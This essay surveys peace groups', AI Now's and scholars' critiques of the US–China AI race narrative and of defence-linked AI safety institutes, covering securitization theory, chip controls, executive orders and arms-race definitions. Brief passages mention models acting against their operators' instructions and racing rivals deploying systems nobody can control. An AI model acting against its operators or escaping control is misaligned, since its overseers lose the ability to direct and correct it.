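# Anti-militarist critiques of the AI race narrative and of national-security AI safety

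## The critics and the terms of the dispute

Politicians and technology executives often describe artificial intelligence as a race, above all between the United States and China, that one side must win. Critics call this the race narrative. It appears in arguments for subsidies, lighter regulation and rapid military adoption of AI. Over the same few years, several governments have set up AI safety institutes to test advanced models, and some institutes now work with defence agencies. Peace activists, arms-control scholars and policy researchers have objected to both developments. They argue that the race narrative makes military AI look necessary, and that safety testing with defence ties makes it look acceptable.

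Some of this criticism is anti-militarist in the full sense, meaning that it starts from opposition to war, to preparation for war and to the political influence of military institutions. Much of it is not, and comes instead from critics who want to ban particular weapons or who think that rushed adoption will weaken the US military. It matters who is making an argument, because one that persuades a pacifist may mean nothing to a defence engineer.

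### Three groups of critics

The oldest group is the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), which grew out of a women's congress at The Hague in 1915 and has opposed war and weapons ever since. Its disarmament programme, Reaching Critical Will, also reports on arms talks, and mainstream researchers use those reports. For example, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, cites its accounts of meetings in Geneva. *WILPF Inputs to the UN Secretary-General's Report on Artificial Intelligence* (Acheson, 2025) urges states to stop using AI in the military domain and to pursue a global prohibition, which would cover software for supply chains and surveillance as well as weapons.

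Jürgen Altmann, Peter Asaro, Noel Sharkey and Robert Sparrow founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a body of scholars, in Sheffield in September 2009. They had learned from one another's papers that they shared a worry about military plans for armed robots. ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009) proposes arms control rather than abolition. The founders wanted states to discuss a ban on armed autonomous systems, nuclear-armed unmanned systems and robot weapons in space. They proposed only limits on range and armament for armed machines under remote human control. A year later, a workshop in Berlin produced a longer statement by majority vote, with open disagreement over ethics and political strategy. The signatories accepted that some long-established uses of automation in weapons might need exceptions.

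ICRAC later co-founded Stop Killer Robots, a campaign that began in 2012. In its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General*, the campaign reports having more than 270 member non-governmental organisations and states its goal as a treaty to prohibit and regulate autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. More recently, ICRAC has turned to AI-enabled targeting, the use of AI to identify, rank or recommend people or objects to attack, whether or not a human approves each one. In its own *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General* (2025), ICRAC argues that militaries must not use AI in targeting insofar as doing so violates international law. WILPF would object just as much to a lawful system.

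The AI Now Institute, a US policy research group, comes to military AI by a different route, through its usual subject, the power of large technology companies. It was founded in 2017, and NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches* introduced it as a New York University centre led by Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker. It has operated independently since mid-2022 and, by its own account, takes money from foundations but not from corporate donors.

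AI Now's main paper on the matter, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), argues from national security's own standards. Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, and Sarah Myers West, its co-executive director, contend that AI developers are using a supposed arms race to push unreliable systems into defence, and that this will make the United States less secure. Good testing, they write, should confirm that a new military technology is fit to prevent casualties while "maximizing the destruction of intended adversaries within the bounds of IHL" (international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict). WILPF would be unlikely to endorse that standard.

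The groups do read one another's work. Acheson cites earlier work by Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker on personal data in commercial AI models, and quotes Elke Schwarz, a political theorist and vice-chair of ICRAC. But critics who cite one another don't necessarily share premises, and readers who find them in the same bibliography can easily attribute one critic's position to another.

### Resolution 79/239

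Two of the three groups submitted their views to the United Nations in the same week, in response to General Assembly resolution 79/239, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024). The resolution, dated 24 December 2024, was the Assembly's first on the subject. For more than a decade, diplomats had discussed military AI mostly as a question about autonomous weapons, in an expert group in Geneva. The Assembly now asked the Secretary-General to collect views "with specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems". This covered everything short of a self-directing weapon, including software that proposes targets for an officer to approve, intelligence analysis and battlefield planning.

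The text is cautiously balanced. The Assembly lists possible benefits in the preamble, including better protection of civilians, alongside dangers such as an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict and harm from biased data. The text also excludes civilian AI, which suits ICRAC, whose focus is what armies do, better than AI Now, whose complaint is largely that commercial models built for general use are moving into defence.

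Acheson filed WILPF's submission on 7 April 2025, and ICRAC filed on 11 April, the last day for inclusion in the printed report. Bruun and colleagues count 49 submissions, 31 of them from member states. Twelve came from civil society, none of them from AI Now. A similar call on autonomous weapons a year earlier drew submissions from 73 states, and Bruun and colleagues read the lower number this time as a sign that governments have thought less about the wider topic.

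The result was the UN Secretary-General's report *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, published in June 2025. António Guterres summarised only what states had told him and put the other replies in an annex, so the critics appear in the document but did not shape its account of the issues. His own conclusions partly agreed with the critics. He called machines with the power and discretion to take human lives "politically unacceptable and morally repugnant", and he urged states to examine how civilian AI was crossing into military use. But he also accepted that AI could make operations more accurate and reduce human error, which WILPF rejects, and he asked for a dedicated UN process, not a prohibition. In December 2025 the Assembly voted by 167 to 5 to hold three days of informal exchanges in Geneva, scheduled for June 2026. The United States, Russia and Israel were among the five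 that voted against.

### How an issue becomes a matter of security

Much of the criticism of race talk describes what scholars of international relations call securitization, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures seem justified. Ole Wæver coined the term, and Barry Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the theory its standard form in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They argued that an issue becomes a security issue when people present it and accept it as one, whether or not there is a real threat, whereas the older view treated security as an objective condition that analysts can measure. A minister who calls a problem a security problem is claiming that ordinary politics is too slow to deal with it.

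The theory breaks this into steps, and a small case will do to illustrate them. According to AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0*, OpenAI has argued that extending fair use to AI development is a security imperative. (Fair use is the US doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent.)

The speaker must have enough authority that others listen. Here it is OpenAI, a leading developer. The speaker names something whose survival is in danger, which Buzan and his co-authors called the referent object. For OpenAI, this is the national security of the United States. The audience is the people who must accept the claim before anything can happen, in this case the federal government, which can press for a change in the rules. The exceptional measure is a step the audience would not otherwise tolerate. Here, it would let companies train models on other people's copyrighted work without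 asking.

For the theorists, a speech alone is only a "securitizing move", and an issue becomes securitized only when the relevant audience accepts the move. OpenAI's argument is therefore a move, and whether it succeeded is a separate question of fact. This distinction is useful throughout the dispute, because quotations about beating China show only that many people have tried the move. To show that it succeeded, one would also need to find the officials or legislators who accepted it and the rule they bent as a result.

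Buzan and his co-authors had threats to survival in mind, but a fair amount of race talk concerns market share or prestige. AI Now refers to the Biden administration's "shift toward securitization of AI in 2024" without saying whether it means the term in the strict sense. The theory also explains how a claim of threat works, not whether the threat is real, and a government can securitize a real danger. Critics who show that a speaker has used the language of emergency still have to show that there is no emergency.

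### Safety and security

The other pair of terms, safety and security, causes needless confusion, partly because the two words overlap in everyday English. *此安全非彼安全* (Zhao, 2026), by Xingyu Zhao, a computer scientist at Wuhan University, offers a rule of thumb taken from the engineers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. Safety is about whether a system will harm its surroundings, while security is about whether threats in the surroundings will harm the system. Zhao's example is a car's perception software, which poses a safety risk if it performs poorly enough to endanger people, even when no part is broken. The risk is one of security if an attacker breaks in remotely or poisons the data. The two can overlap, since a malicious software update may lead to a crash.

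Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. Zhao argues that this leaves Chinese engineers no easy way to record the difference in a title, a standard or a review form, though he doesn't think they are confused about it. He proposes a second word, *anbao*, for security. The overlap also matters for diplomacy, because anyone translating a Chinese statement on AI has to choose between "safety" and "security" for *anquan*, and the choice can change what Beijing appears to be worried about.

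An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models for failures and for dangerous abilities, such as helping with weapons or cyberattacks. It usually works with the companies that build the models and advises its government on what it finds. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (Opinio Juris, 2025) reports that the US body became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. When the UK government announced its change, it gave chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of the institute's concerns. These all involve a human wrongdoer, whereas a targeting tool that mistakes a civilian for a fighter is a safety problem in Zhao's sense even though there is no attacker.

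AI researchers also use "safety" in a way that Khlaaf and Myers West dislike. In AI laboratories the word often refers to alignment, the effort to make a model pursue the goals its makers intend, or to tests of whether a model has dangerous capabilities. Khlaaf and Myers West use the older engineering sense, in which safety means keeping the risk that a system will affect its environment in hazardous ways to a level that society has agreed to tolerate. On that view, safety belongs to a particular system doing a particular job in a particular place, so nobody can certify a model as safe in general, any more than an aviation regulator can certify a generic vehicle.

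This part of their case is strong. Their argument is weaker when they treat the laboratories' concerns as speculation outside the proper field of safety. Khlaaf still took this position in November 2026, when, according to the AI Now Institute's summary of her comments to WIRED, she distinguished real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims". But a model that acts against its operators' instructions is a system harming its surroundings, so it falls within the engineers' own definition of safety.

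### Four claims, and who makes them

The critique as a whole comes down to four claims about cause and effect, and no group makes all of them.

The AI Now Institute claims that the race narrative drives policy. It traces how, from the mid-2010s, industry-motivated actors invoked competition with China against a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust reforms and an AI accountability bill. It then describes a newer phase in which the same narrative is used to support subsidies, direct investment and export controls. WILPF's Acheson instead sees profit as the main force, and argues that companies would want military contracts with or without a Chinese rival. If that is right, the narrative may be more of an excuse than a cause.

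A bolder claim is that the narrative creates the race it describes. It would do so through a security dilemma, in which one state's defensive steps look threatening to another, which responds in kind. None of the three groups quite says this. ICRAC comes closest when it charges that the supposed need for speed in targeting rests on a "circular logic" that perpetuates an arms race. But that doesn't mean the logic started the race, and ICRAC is discussing the automation of warfare, not a general contest for AI supremacy. The critics also disagree about whether a race exists. ICRAC says that one has developed, and Acheson lists military AI programmes from France to South Korea under the heading of arms racing. Khlaaf and Myers West write of a "purported" race. Both views could be right if exaggerated talk has since produced real competition, but a defender of the bolder claim would have to prove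 that it has.

ICRAC and WILPF both argue that race thinking is used to justify faster killing. ICRAC focuses on the military demand to produce targets faster than an opponent can, and WILPF on AI that helps advanced militaries kill "more efficiently". Both groups cite Israel's operations in Gaza. That evidence is relevant to speed and the treatment of civilians, but it is only loosely connected to the race narrative, since Israel was not competing with China there. A general desire for speed could exist without a belief in a US–China contest, and vice versa.

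The last claim, made mostly by AI Now, is that safety bodies with ties to defence narrow the meaning of safety and lend military AI legitimacy by making it appear lawful, responsible or normal. The *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) treats the British institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards military uses of advanced AI. Khlaaf and Myers West add that loose testing gives military AI systems a "veneer of safety". WILPF raises the subject once, when Acheson objects to US officials telling the American institute's research partners to drop "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills expected of them. ICRAC's submission and mission statement cover weapons, targeting and the pace of war but do not discuss safety institutes.

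AI Now and WILPF agree that the idea of safety has narrowed, but they object to different losses. Khlaaf and Myers West of AI Now are concerned with the loss of the engineering discipline required of nuclear plants and aircraft. Acheson of WILPF, in a passage about bias, is concerned with the loss of fairness to the people a system sorts and judges. An institute could address one of these concerns without addressing the other.

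## Who promotes the AI race narrative and what it is used to justify

AI Now's claim that the race narrative drives policy is easier to check than the critics' other claims, because people have mostly promoted the narrative in public. Their speeches, testimony, advertisements and filings show fairly clearly what they stood to gain, but it is much less clear whether the narrative led officials to do anything they wouldn't have done anyway.

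### From China's plan to Schmidt's commission

In July 2017 China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan. According to *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the planners wanted China to be the world's "primary" leader in AI by 2030, with an industry worth $150 billion. They also wanted China to "firmly seize the strategic initiative" in international competition over the technology. The language of competition therefore came from China as well as the United States, though Beijing and Washington may have been competing for different things.

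American defence and technology circles reacted at once. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a May 2026 Transformer article by the journalist Liu, describes a sponsored piece in The Atlantic by the consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS. Booz Allen and CSIS compared the technological contest with the space race and said it might matter more. Booz Allen is a defence contractor, so it stood to gain from the spending such a contest would bring.

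On 1 November 2017, Eric Schmidt told a conference of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that China would catch up with the United States in AI by 2020, pass it by 2025 and dominate the industry by 2030. Schmidt was executive chairman of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and also chaired a Pentagon advisory board. He wanted the government to treat AI as a national priority, spend more on basic research and let in more foreign computer scientists.

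According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep pace. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) One official later concluded that the story was just a sales pitch. In securitization theory's terms, Altman made a securitizing move and at least part of his audience rejected it.

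Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. Schmidt became its chair, and its members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google. In their final report in 2021, the commissioners warned that the United States was not ready to compete with China. They asked for more federal research money, a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI providers, and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. Companies that sold cloud computing to the government could expect to profit from much of this.

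But the commissioners also called the concentration of AI in a few large firms a threat to American competitiveness, as the AI Now Institute acknowledges in a 2023 essay and timeline on the race. AI Now objects that later proposals kept the public funding but mostly dropped this concern. It cites a planned national computing resource for researchers, which would probably have had to license its infrastructure from the same large firms.

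The commission closed in October 2021. That month Schmidt founded a private successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, with the same leadership and much the same aims. AI Now sees this continuity as evidence that the race narrative, once an occasional talking point, now had an institution with staff and funding behind it.

### The race as an argument against regulation

Technology companies were meanwhile citing Chinese competition to argue against regulation at home. In April 2018 an Associated Press photographer photographed Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a congressional hearing, which said that breaking up Facebook "strengthens Chinese companies". He also argued that restrictions on facial recognition could leave American firms behind Chinese ones.

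The AI Now Institute documents the antitrust fight of 2021 in the most detail. Members of Congress had proposed bills to limit mergers by the largest platforms and make them share data with other companies. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook, responded with a white paper arguing that the bills posed national security risks because they would expose American data and intellectual property, hamper cybersecurity and favour foreign rivals. Twelve former senior defence officials then signed a letter making similar arguments. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to big technology companies.

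A vice-president of the US Chamber of Commerce made the same case in 2022 against a federal privacy bill, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act. The comparison with China was poor in both debates, because American companies' Chinese rivals were regulated too. Beijing was tightening its data protection rules and taking antitrust action against Alibaba and Tencent.

None of those bills became law, as the industry wanted, but that doesn't show that the China argument defeated them. The privacy bill stalled largely because California's leaders did not want a weaker federal law to override their own. The Biden administration rejected the argument in its July 2021 order on competition, writing that the answer to foreign monopolies was not "the tolerance of domestic monopolization". AI Now quotes the order as a sign that the government had not fully accepted the narrative.

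In 2024, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that California's SB 1047, a bill to make developers test powerful models for safety, would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. His stated reason was that it singled out models by their size and cost and ignored how people would use them. He did not give helping China as a reason.

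### One narrative and two opposite policies

From about 2023, companies also used the race to seek government support and defence work, a phase the AI Now Institute calls the "AI arms race 2.0". Once officials treat economic and military strength as the same goal, AI firms can present their own growth as a national interest and any demand for accountability as harm to the nation. AI Now adds that these firms may come to seem so strategically important that a government would feel obliged to rescue them if they were failing.

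*When the Chips Are Down*, a paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, is the most detailed attempt to trace who promoted the race narrative. Liu's article in Transformer, which Hashim edits, draws heavily on it. Liu sets public statements about China by executives and officials beside the speakers' contracts, investments and career moves, and beside the policies that followed. This is good evidence of motive and timing but weaker evidence of cause, because Liu does not compare these policies with similar decisions that officials made without talk of a race.

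Liu also discloses a conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, is Transformer's main funder and supports the centre where Liu is a resident journalist. It also funded RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, two research organisations whose people helped shape Biden's policy.

That policy was containment. Some officials believed that AGI might arrive soon and that whoever built it first would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told a summit held by Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. Three weeks later the administration restricted China's access to those chips and to the machines that make them.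 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, became a prominent supporter of such controls.

Trump's advisers kept the race narrative but used it to justify a different policy. David Sacks, who ran AI policy at the White House until March 2026, defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", which is a reason to sell American chips widely, including to China. Nvidia, which makes most of these chips, had been arguing much the same. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the administration's decision to let Nvidia ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions as a sign that the United States has not raced consistently.

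The race narrative can justify both withholding chips from China and selling them, so it doesn't by itself explain which policy officials chose. That depended more on what they believed about AGI and which companies they listened to. Officials who think that AGI is close, and that the first to build it wins everything, have reason to cut China off, while those who think AI will spread gradually, like earlier technologies, have reason to sell.

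The chip controls also count against the idea that the narrative is only a tool for industry, because they hurt some of the largest American technology firms. The AI Now Institute concedes that the controls made the race a "double-edged sword", since they closed a huge market to American hardware firms and left Nvidia and Oracle deeply unhappy. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) notes that Nvidia took a multibillion-dollar charge for unsold stock after the government later required licences for the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market.

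Yet this episode is also the best evidence that the narrative can change decisions, because officials accepted the claim of a threat and took an exceptional measure against the wishes of a powerful company. Fear of China overrode commercial interests for a few years, but by October 2025, Phenomenal World (2025) was describing the consensus behind the controls as breaking down, partly because American technology firms wanted foreign sales.

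### "Winning the Race" and after

Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, attended Trump's inauguration in January 2025 and ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post the next day. It read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War" and linked to a letter with a five-point plan. Wang had earlier told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. Scale AI prepares data for training AI models and had won a Defense Department deal worth $249 million in 2022, so more military spending on AI would probably bring it more business.

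Democrats used the same language. Days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that month, Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, said that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment", as Liu and Widder (2026) recall in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*.

Companies then had a chance to shape policy directly when the White House asked for comments on a national AI plan. Transformer counts more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's reply, which tied all its proposals to the rivalry, from faster data centre construction to looser copyright rules. In July 2025, the administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. Its premise, repeated on the government's website *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, is that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The plan recommends fewer regulatory barriers, faster infrastructure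 approval, less state regulation and faster government purchasing of AI, especially by the Defense Department. Michael Kratsios, one of the three officials who signed its introduction, was once a managing director at Scale AI.

What the companies got closely resembles what they asked for. This does not show who persuaded whom, because Trump had appointed people who already agreed with the companies, and several of those people came from the companies themselves.

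By 2026 the race narrative evidently no longer depended on the heads of the leading AI companies, and President Trump was using it against some of those who had helped to spread it. On 12 September Amodei said that the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed. The next day Trump said that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted it to stay there because "whoever wins AI wins". He blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces", according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026).

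On 29 September the administration did then act, announcing an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with companies. But *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

### Abiri's "Regulation Sacrifice"

Many critics of the narrative dispute that there is a race, but Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, takes the rivalry as given. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), he asks whether dropping safety rules would help a country win. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that it would. On this view, a government accepts some risk now, gets ahead, and later writes the rules from a position of strength.

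For this to work, the lead must last, regulation must slow developers enough to matter, and the extra speed must do more for national security than the lost safeguards would have done. Abiri rejects each assumption. He argues that leads are short because AI is software and its abilities spread quickly, and cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. He also argues that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty about liability. His evidence for this is thinner. Much of the research on regulation and innovation is, as he acknowledges, about environmental rules, and it isn't obvious how far lessons from car emissions apply to AI models.

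On security, he argues that in the near term, cyberattacks and AI-generated disinformation will become harder to contain without rules on disclosure and liability. He adds that models could help small groups make biological weapons a little later, and that in the longer run, rivals racing towards AGI would have reason to deploy systems that nobody can control.

Both rivals would end up less secure if they dropped safety checks to get ahead. Suppose the United States stops requiring developers to check whether a new model could help someone build a pathogen. American companies gain a few weeks. China, afraid of falling behind, drops its own check, and the advantage disappears. Both countries now have untested models that a terrorist in either country could misuse, and neither wants to be the first to bring the check back.

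This is a real risk, but Abiri's evidence that it has already happened between the United States and China is limited. His main Chinese example is the July 2023 rules for generative AI. Regulators dropped a proposed licensing requirement from these rules but kept security assessments, algorithm filings and strict content controls. They acted a year and a half before Trump began to dismantle American rules, so they cannot have been responding to him. Abiri acknowledges that the evidence on Beijing's motives is more circumstantial than the American record.

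Some defenders of racing would also reject Abiri's first step. If AI speeds up AI research, even a short lead could grow very large, and past figures on how quickly rivals caught up would be a poor guide. Abiri's answer has to rest on his warning about control, since a country that wins a race to build a system it cannot control gains no security, however long its lead.

### The executive order of May 2026

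Trump postponed an executive order on AI in May 2026 and gave the race as his reason. The order was a response to Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding ways to attack software. It would have set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) point out in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that the drafters had explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing.

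The White House called off the signing of the AI executive order on 21 May, about three hours before the ceremony. Trump told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody", and said he did not want to get in the way of that lead (Fortune, *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*, 2026). Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, had telephoned Trump that morning and reportedly warned that voluntary review could harden into licensing and slow American companies down. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Musk and Zuckerberg, who were both building rival models, made similar calls. The industry was divided, as Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they favoured the scheme.

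Sources gave other explanations for the delay. Some told Nextgov/FCW that several chief executives could not get to the ceremony (*White House postpones signing of AI executive order*, 2026). Another, quoted by Frazier and Rozenshtein, said that Trump "just hates regulation". If so, he might have mentioned China because it sounds better than his real reason.

Trump signed the order twelve days later. Its text was nearly identical to the leaked draft, according to *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026). One difference was that the government now asked for access up to 30 days before release, as *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports. So if the race argument had any effect, it delayed a voluntary scheme by less than two weeks and perhaps shortened its review period. After the signing, the administration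 also used competition to promote the order. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presented it as a way to keep the United States "the global leader in AI innovation".

### Did the narrative change decisions?

Three AI companies loosened their rules on military use in little more than a year. In January 2024 OpenAI removed a ban on using its tools for "military and warfare". In November 2024 Meta announced that the US government could use its Llama models for national security. In February 2025 Google dropped a ban on weapons work that it had adopted after employees protested in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage. The AI Now Institute links the changes to the Biden administration's turn towards treating AI as a security matter in 2024. The timing fits Google and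 Meta better than OpenAI, which changed its rules nine months before Biden's national security memorandum on AI. Abiri notes that Google's executives invoked the race, writing that "democracies should lead" in a global competition, but Acheson's explanation, profit, fits the changes just as well. Belief in the race also does not by itself make a company accept whatever the military wants. Anthropic, whose chief executive is among the most vocal in warning about China, later fell out with the Pentagon over limits on military use.

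Military budgets are a rough measure of the narrative's influence. A host of the podcast Computer Says Maybe argues that Congress gives "effectively blank checks" for military AI in response to calls to "Beat China". According to Transformer, the Pentagon's request for AI funding more than doubled, from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Schmidt's commission had wanted a fivefold rise. Some of the increase would probably have happened anyway, because AI was improving fast and armies tend to buy useful technology.

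The race narrative has had the least success in legislatures. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, after supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the race to China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws, but states kept making them. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027, according to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

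These laws show that politicians can hear the race argument for years and still regulate, though legislators might have passed stricter laws without it. SB 53 is milder than the bill Newsom vetoed. Many voters also seem unpersuaded. Kahn reports that 79% of Republican voters wanted the government to test AI models before release, according to a May 2026 poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. Presidents and their advisers have been more receptive to the argument. They can restrict a chip or postpone an order without a vote, and they are often easier for a company to reach.

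## Whether there is an AI race, and whether believing in one creates it

If the United States and China really are in a race that one of them must win, it hardly matters that companies with something to sell helped spread the idea. But the word "race" implies that the two countries compete, that the contest has a finish line, that the winner will stay ahead, and that the contest is largely military. Most critics accept that there is competition and dispute the rest. Peter Asaro, one of ICRAC's founders, raised the ambiguity in the title of a 2019 law-journal article, *What is an 'Artificial Intelligence Arms Race' Anyway?*

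### What the two countries are competing for

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, one of the earlier critiques of race talk, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) accepted that the talk reflected real changes. Research groups were competing for a small pool of skilled people, and China had announced that it meant to lead the world in AI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, still regards rivalry as inevitable for now. But he and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argue in The Wire China that China doesn't appear to be racing towards AGI. They report that most of Beijing's influential advisers see current methods as promising but probably inadequate for AGI, and that the leadership has not made AGI a national target.

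Chinese policy documents mostly support the critics. According to Transformer, the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI plan, focuses on spreading AI through the economy and does not mention AGI or superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). The five-year plan of March 2026 does promise, in cautious wording, to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Stronger evidence is that the government has made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power, which a state-led AGI project would probably require. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in 2026 that Chinese policymakers and companies are mostly running several different AI races, including one to make models more efficient.

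The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI, and the Chinese government could still adopt that goal. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke conclude that, for now, American companies are racing one another to AGI and using the prospect of Chinese AGI to justify it.

### Finish lines and lasting leads

The Trump administration's action plan compares the contest with the space race, which had an obvious end when astronauts reached the Moon. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that the AI contest has no such end. Military uses of AI accumulate, and a country that is ahead this year has to keep working to be ahead next year. They can think of only a few ways to win permanently. The leader would have to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research, or threaten it into permanent submission. Arbel and Tokson write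 that if officials have that in mind, they should say so and let the public debate it.

They also doubt that a lead would last, because knowledge about AI leaks. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and revealed little about how it worked. Competitors still learned from the release that the approach was worth pursuing, and DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later. Rivals can also train a model on another model's answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of doing this with more than 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. On this account, American laboratories that move faster also help their Chinese competitors move faster.

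Some technological leads last for decades. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, and explain that these depend on factories, huge investments and practical know-how that nobody can copy from a published paper. An AI model is easier to imitate, and its users can switch to a competitor that charges less.

Their argument, like Abiri's, faces the objection that a small lead could grow once AI does AI research. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes how the leader could then interfere with its rival's development. Arbel and Tokson reply that returns normally diminish and that progress will eventually run into limits on hardware and electricity. They may be right, but this is a forecast, and laboratories already give their models a growing share of the research. Critics who say that no lead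 can last assume that this process will stay slow or that rivals will soon copy it.

### Arms races and defence budgets

In an essay called "The frame problem", Heather Roff, also at Cambridge, objected to the military part of the metaphor. Mecklin (2019), in *Dealing realistically with the artificial intelligence revolution*, quotes Roff as writing that technological competition across whole economies "is not really an arms race". Roff also thought the phrase was dangerous because a government that sees economic competition in military terms may adopt policies that escalate the rivalry and make actual conflict more likely.

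Paul Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, agrees with Roff, but he is not a pacifist and wants the United States to compete. He points out that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile. He then applies Michael D. Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race, in which two or more states increase their military spending abnormally fast at the same time because of their rivalry rather than domestic politics. The states must also have roughly comparable capabilities and closely linked foreign and defence policies. Wallace put normal spending growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, while growth in an arms race exceeds 10 percent and can reach 25.

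The United States and China arguably meet the other conditions, but Scharre finds that they do not meet the one on spending. Bloomberg Government estimated that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in the 2020 fiscal year, about 0.7 percent of its budget. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at roughly 1 percent. Britain and Germany before 1914, and the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War, devoted far more to the weapons they were competing over.

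But Wallace's test is about total military spending, so it could miss a race in a single technology. The Pentagon's requests for AI funding rose by about 31 percent a year between 2021 and 2024, before adjusting for inflation. That is well above Wallace's threshold, though new programmes often grow quickly from a small base. Defense One's *The International-Relations Argument Against Killer Robots* (2015) defines an arms race more loosely, as any interactive competition in which rival states build up particular weapons technologies, capabilities or personnel over time. Military AI may well meet that definition. Scharre is therefore right that AI has not produced an arms race in overall spending, but there could still be a narrower race in, say, autonomous drones.

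### How a belief could make itself true

Even if there is no race now, belief in one could produce it through the security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis described in 1978. Suppose the United States builds AI tools to protect its networks, and Chinese officials can't tell whether those tools could also attack theirs. They expand their own programme as a precaution. American officials then take the expansion as proof that they were right to worry.

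Scharre notes the political scientist Charles Glaser's point that making a rival less secure can deter it from attacking, and that arming is sometimes rational even when the other side will respond. Arming becomes a problem if the response leaves both states poorer and no safer, or makes war worse. Germany's interest in chemical weapons before and during the First World War came partly from fear of what France was doing with poison gas. Both sides ended up using gas, which increased soldiers' suffering without giving either side a significant advantage.

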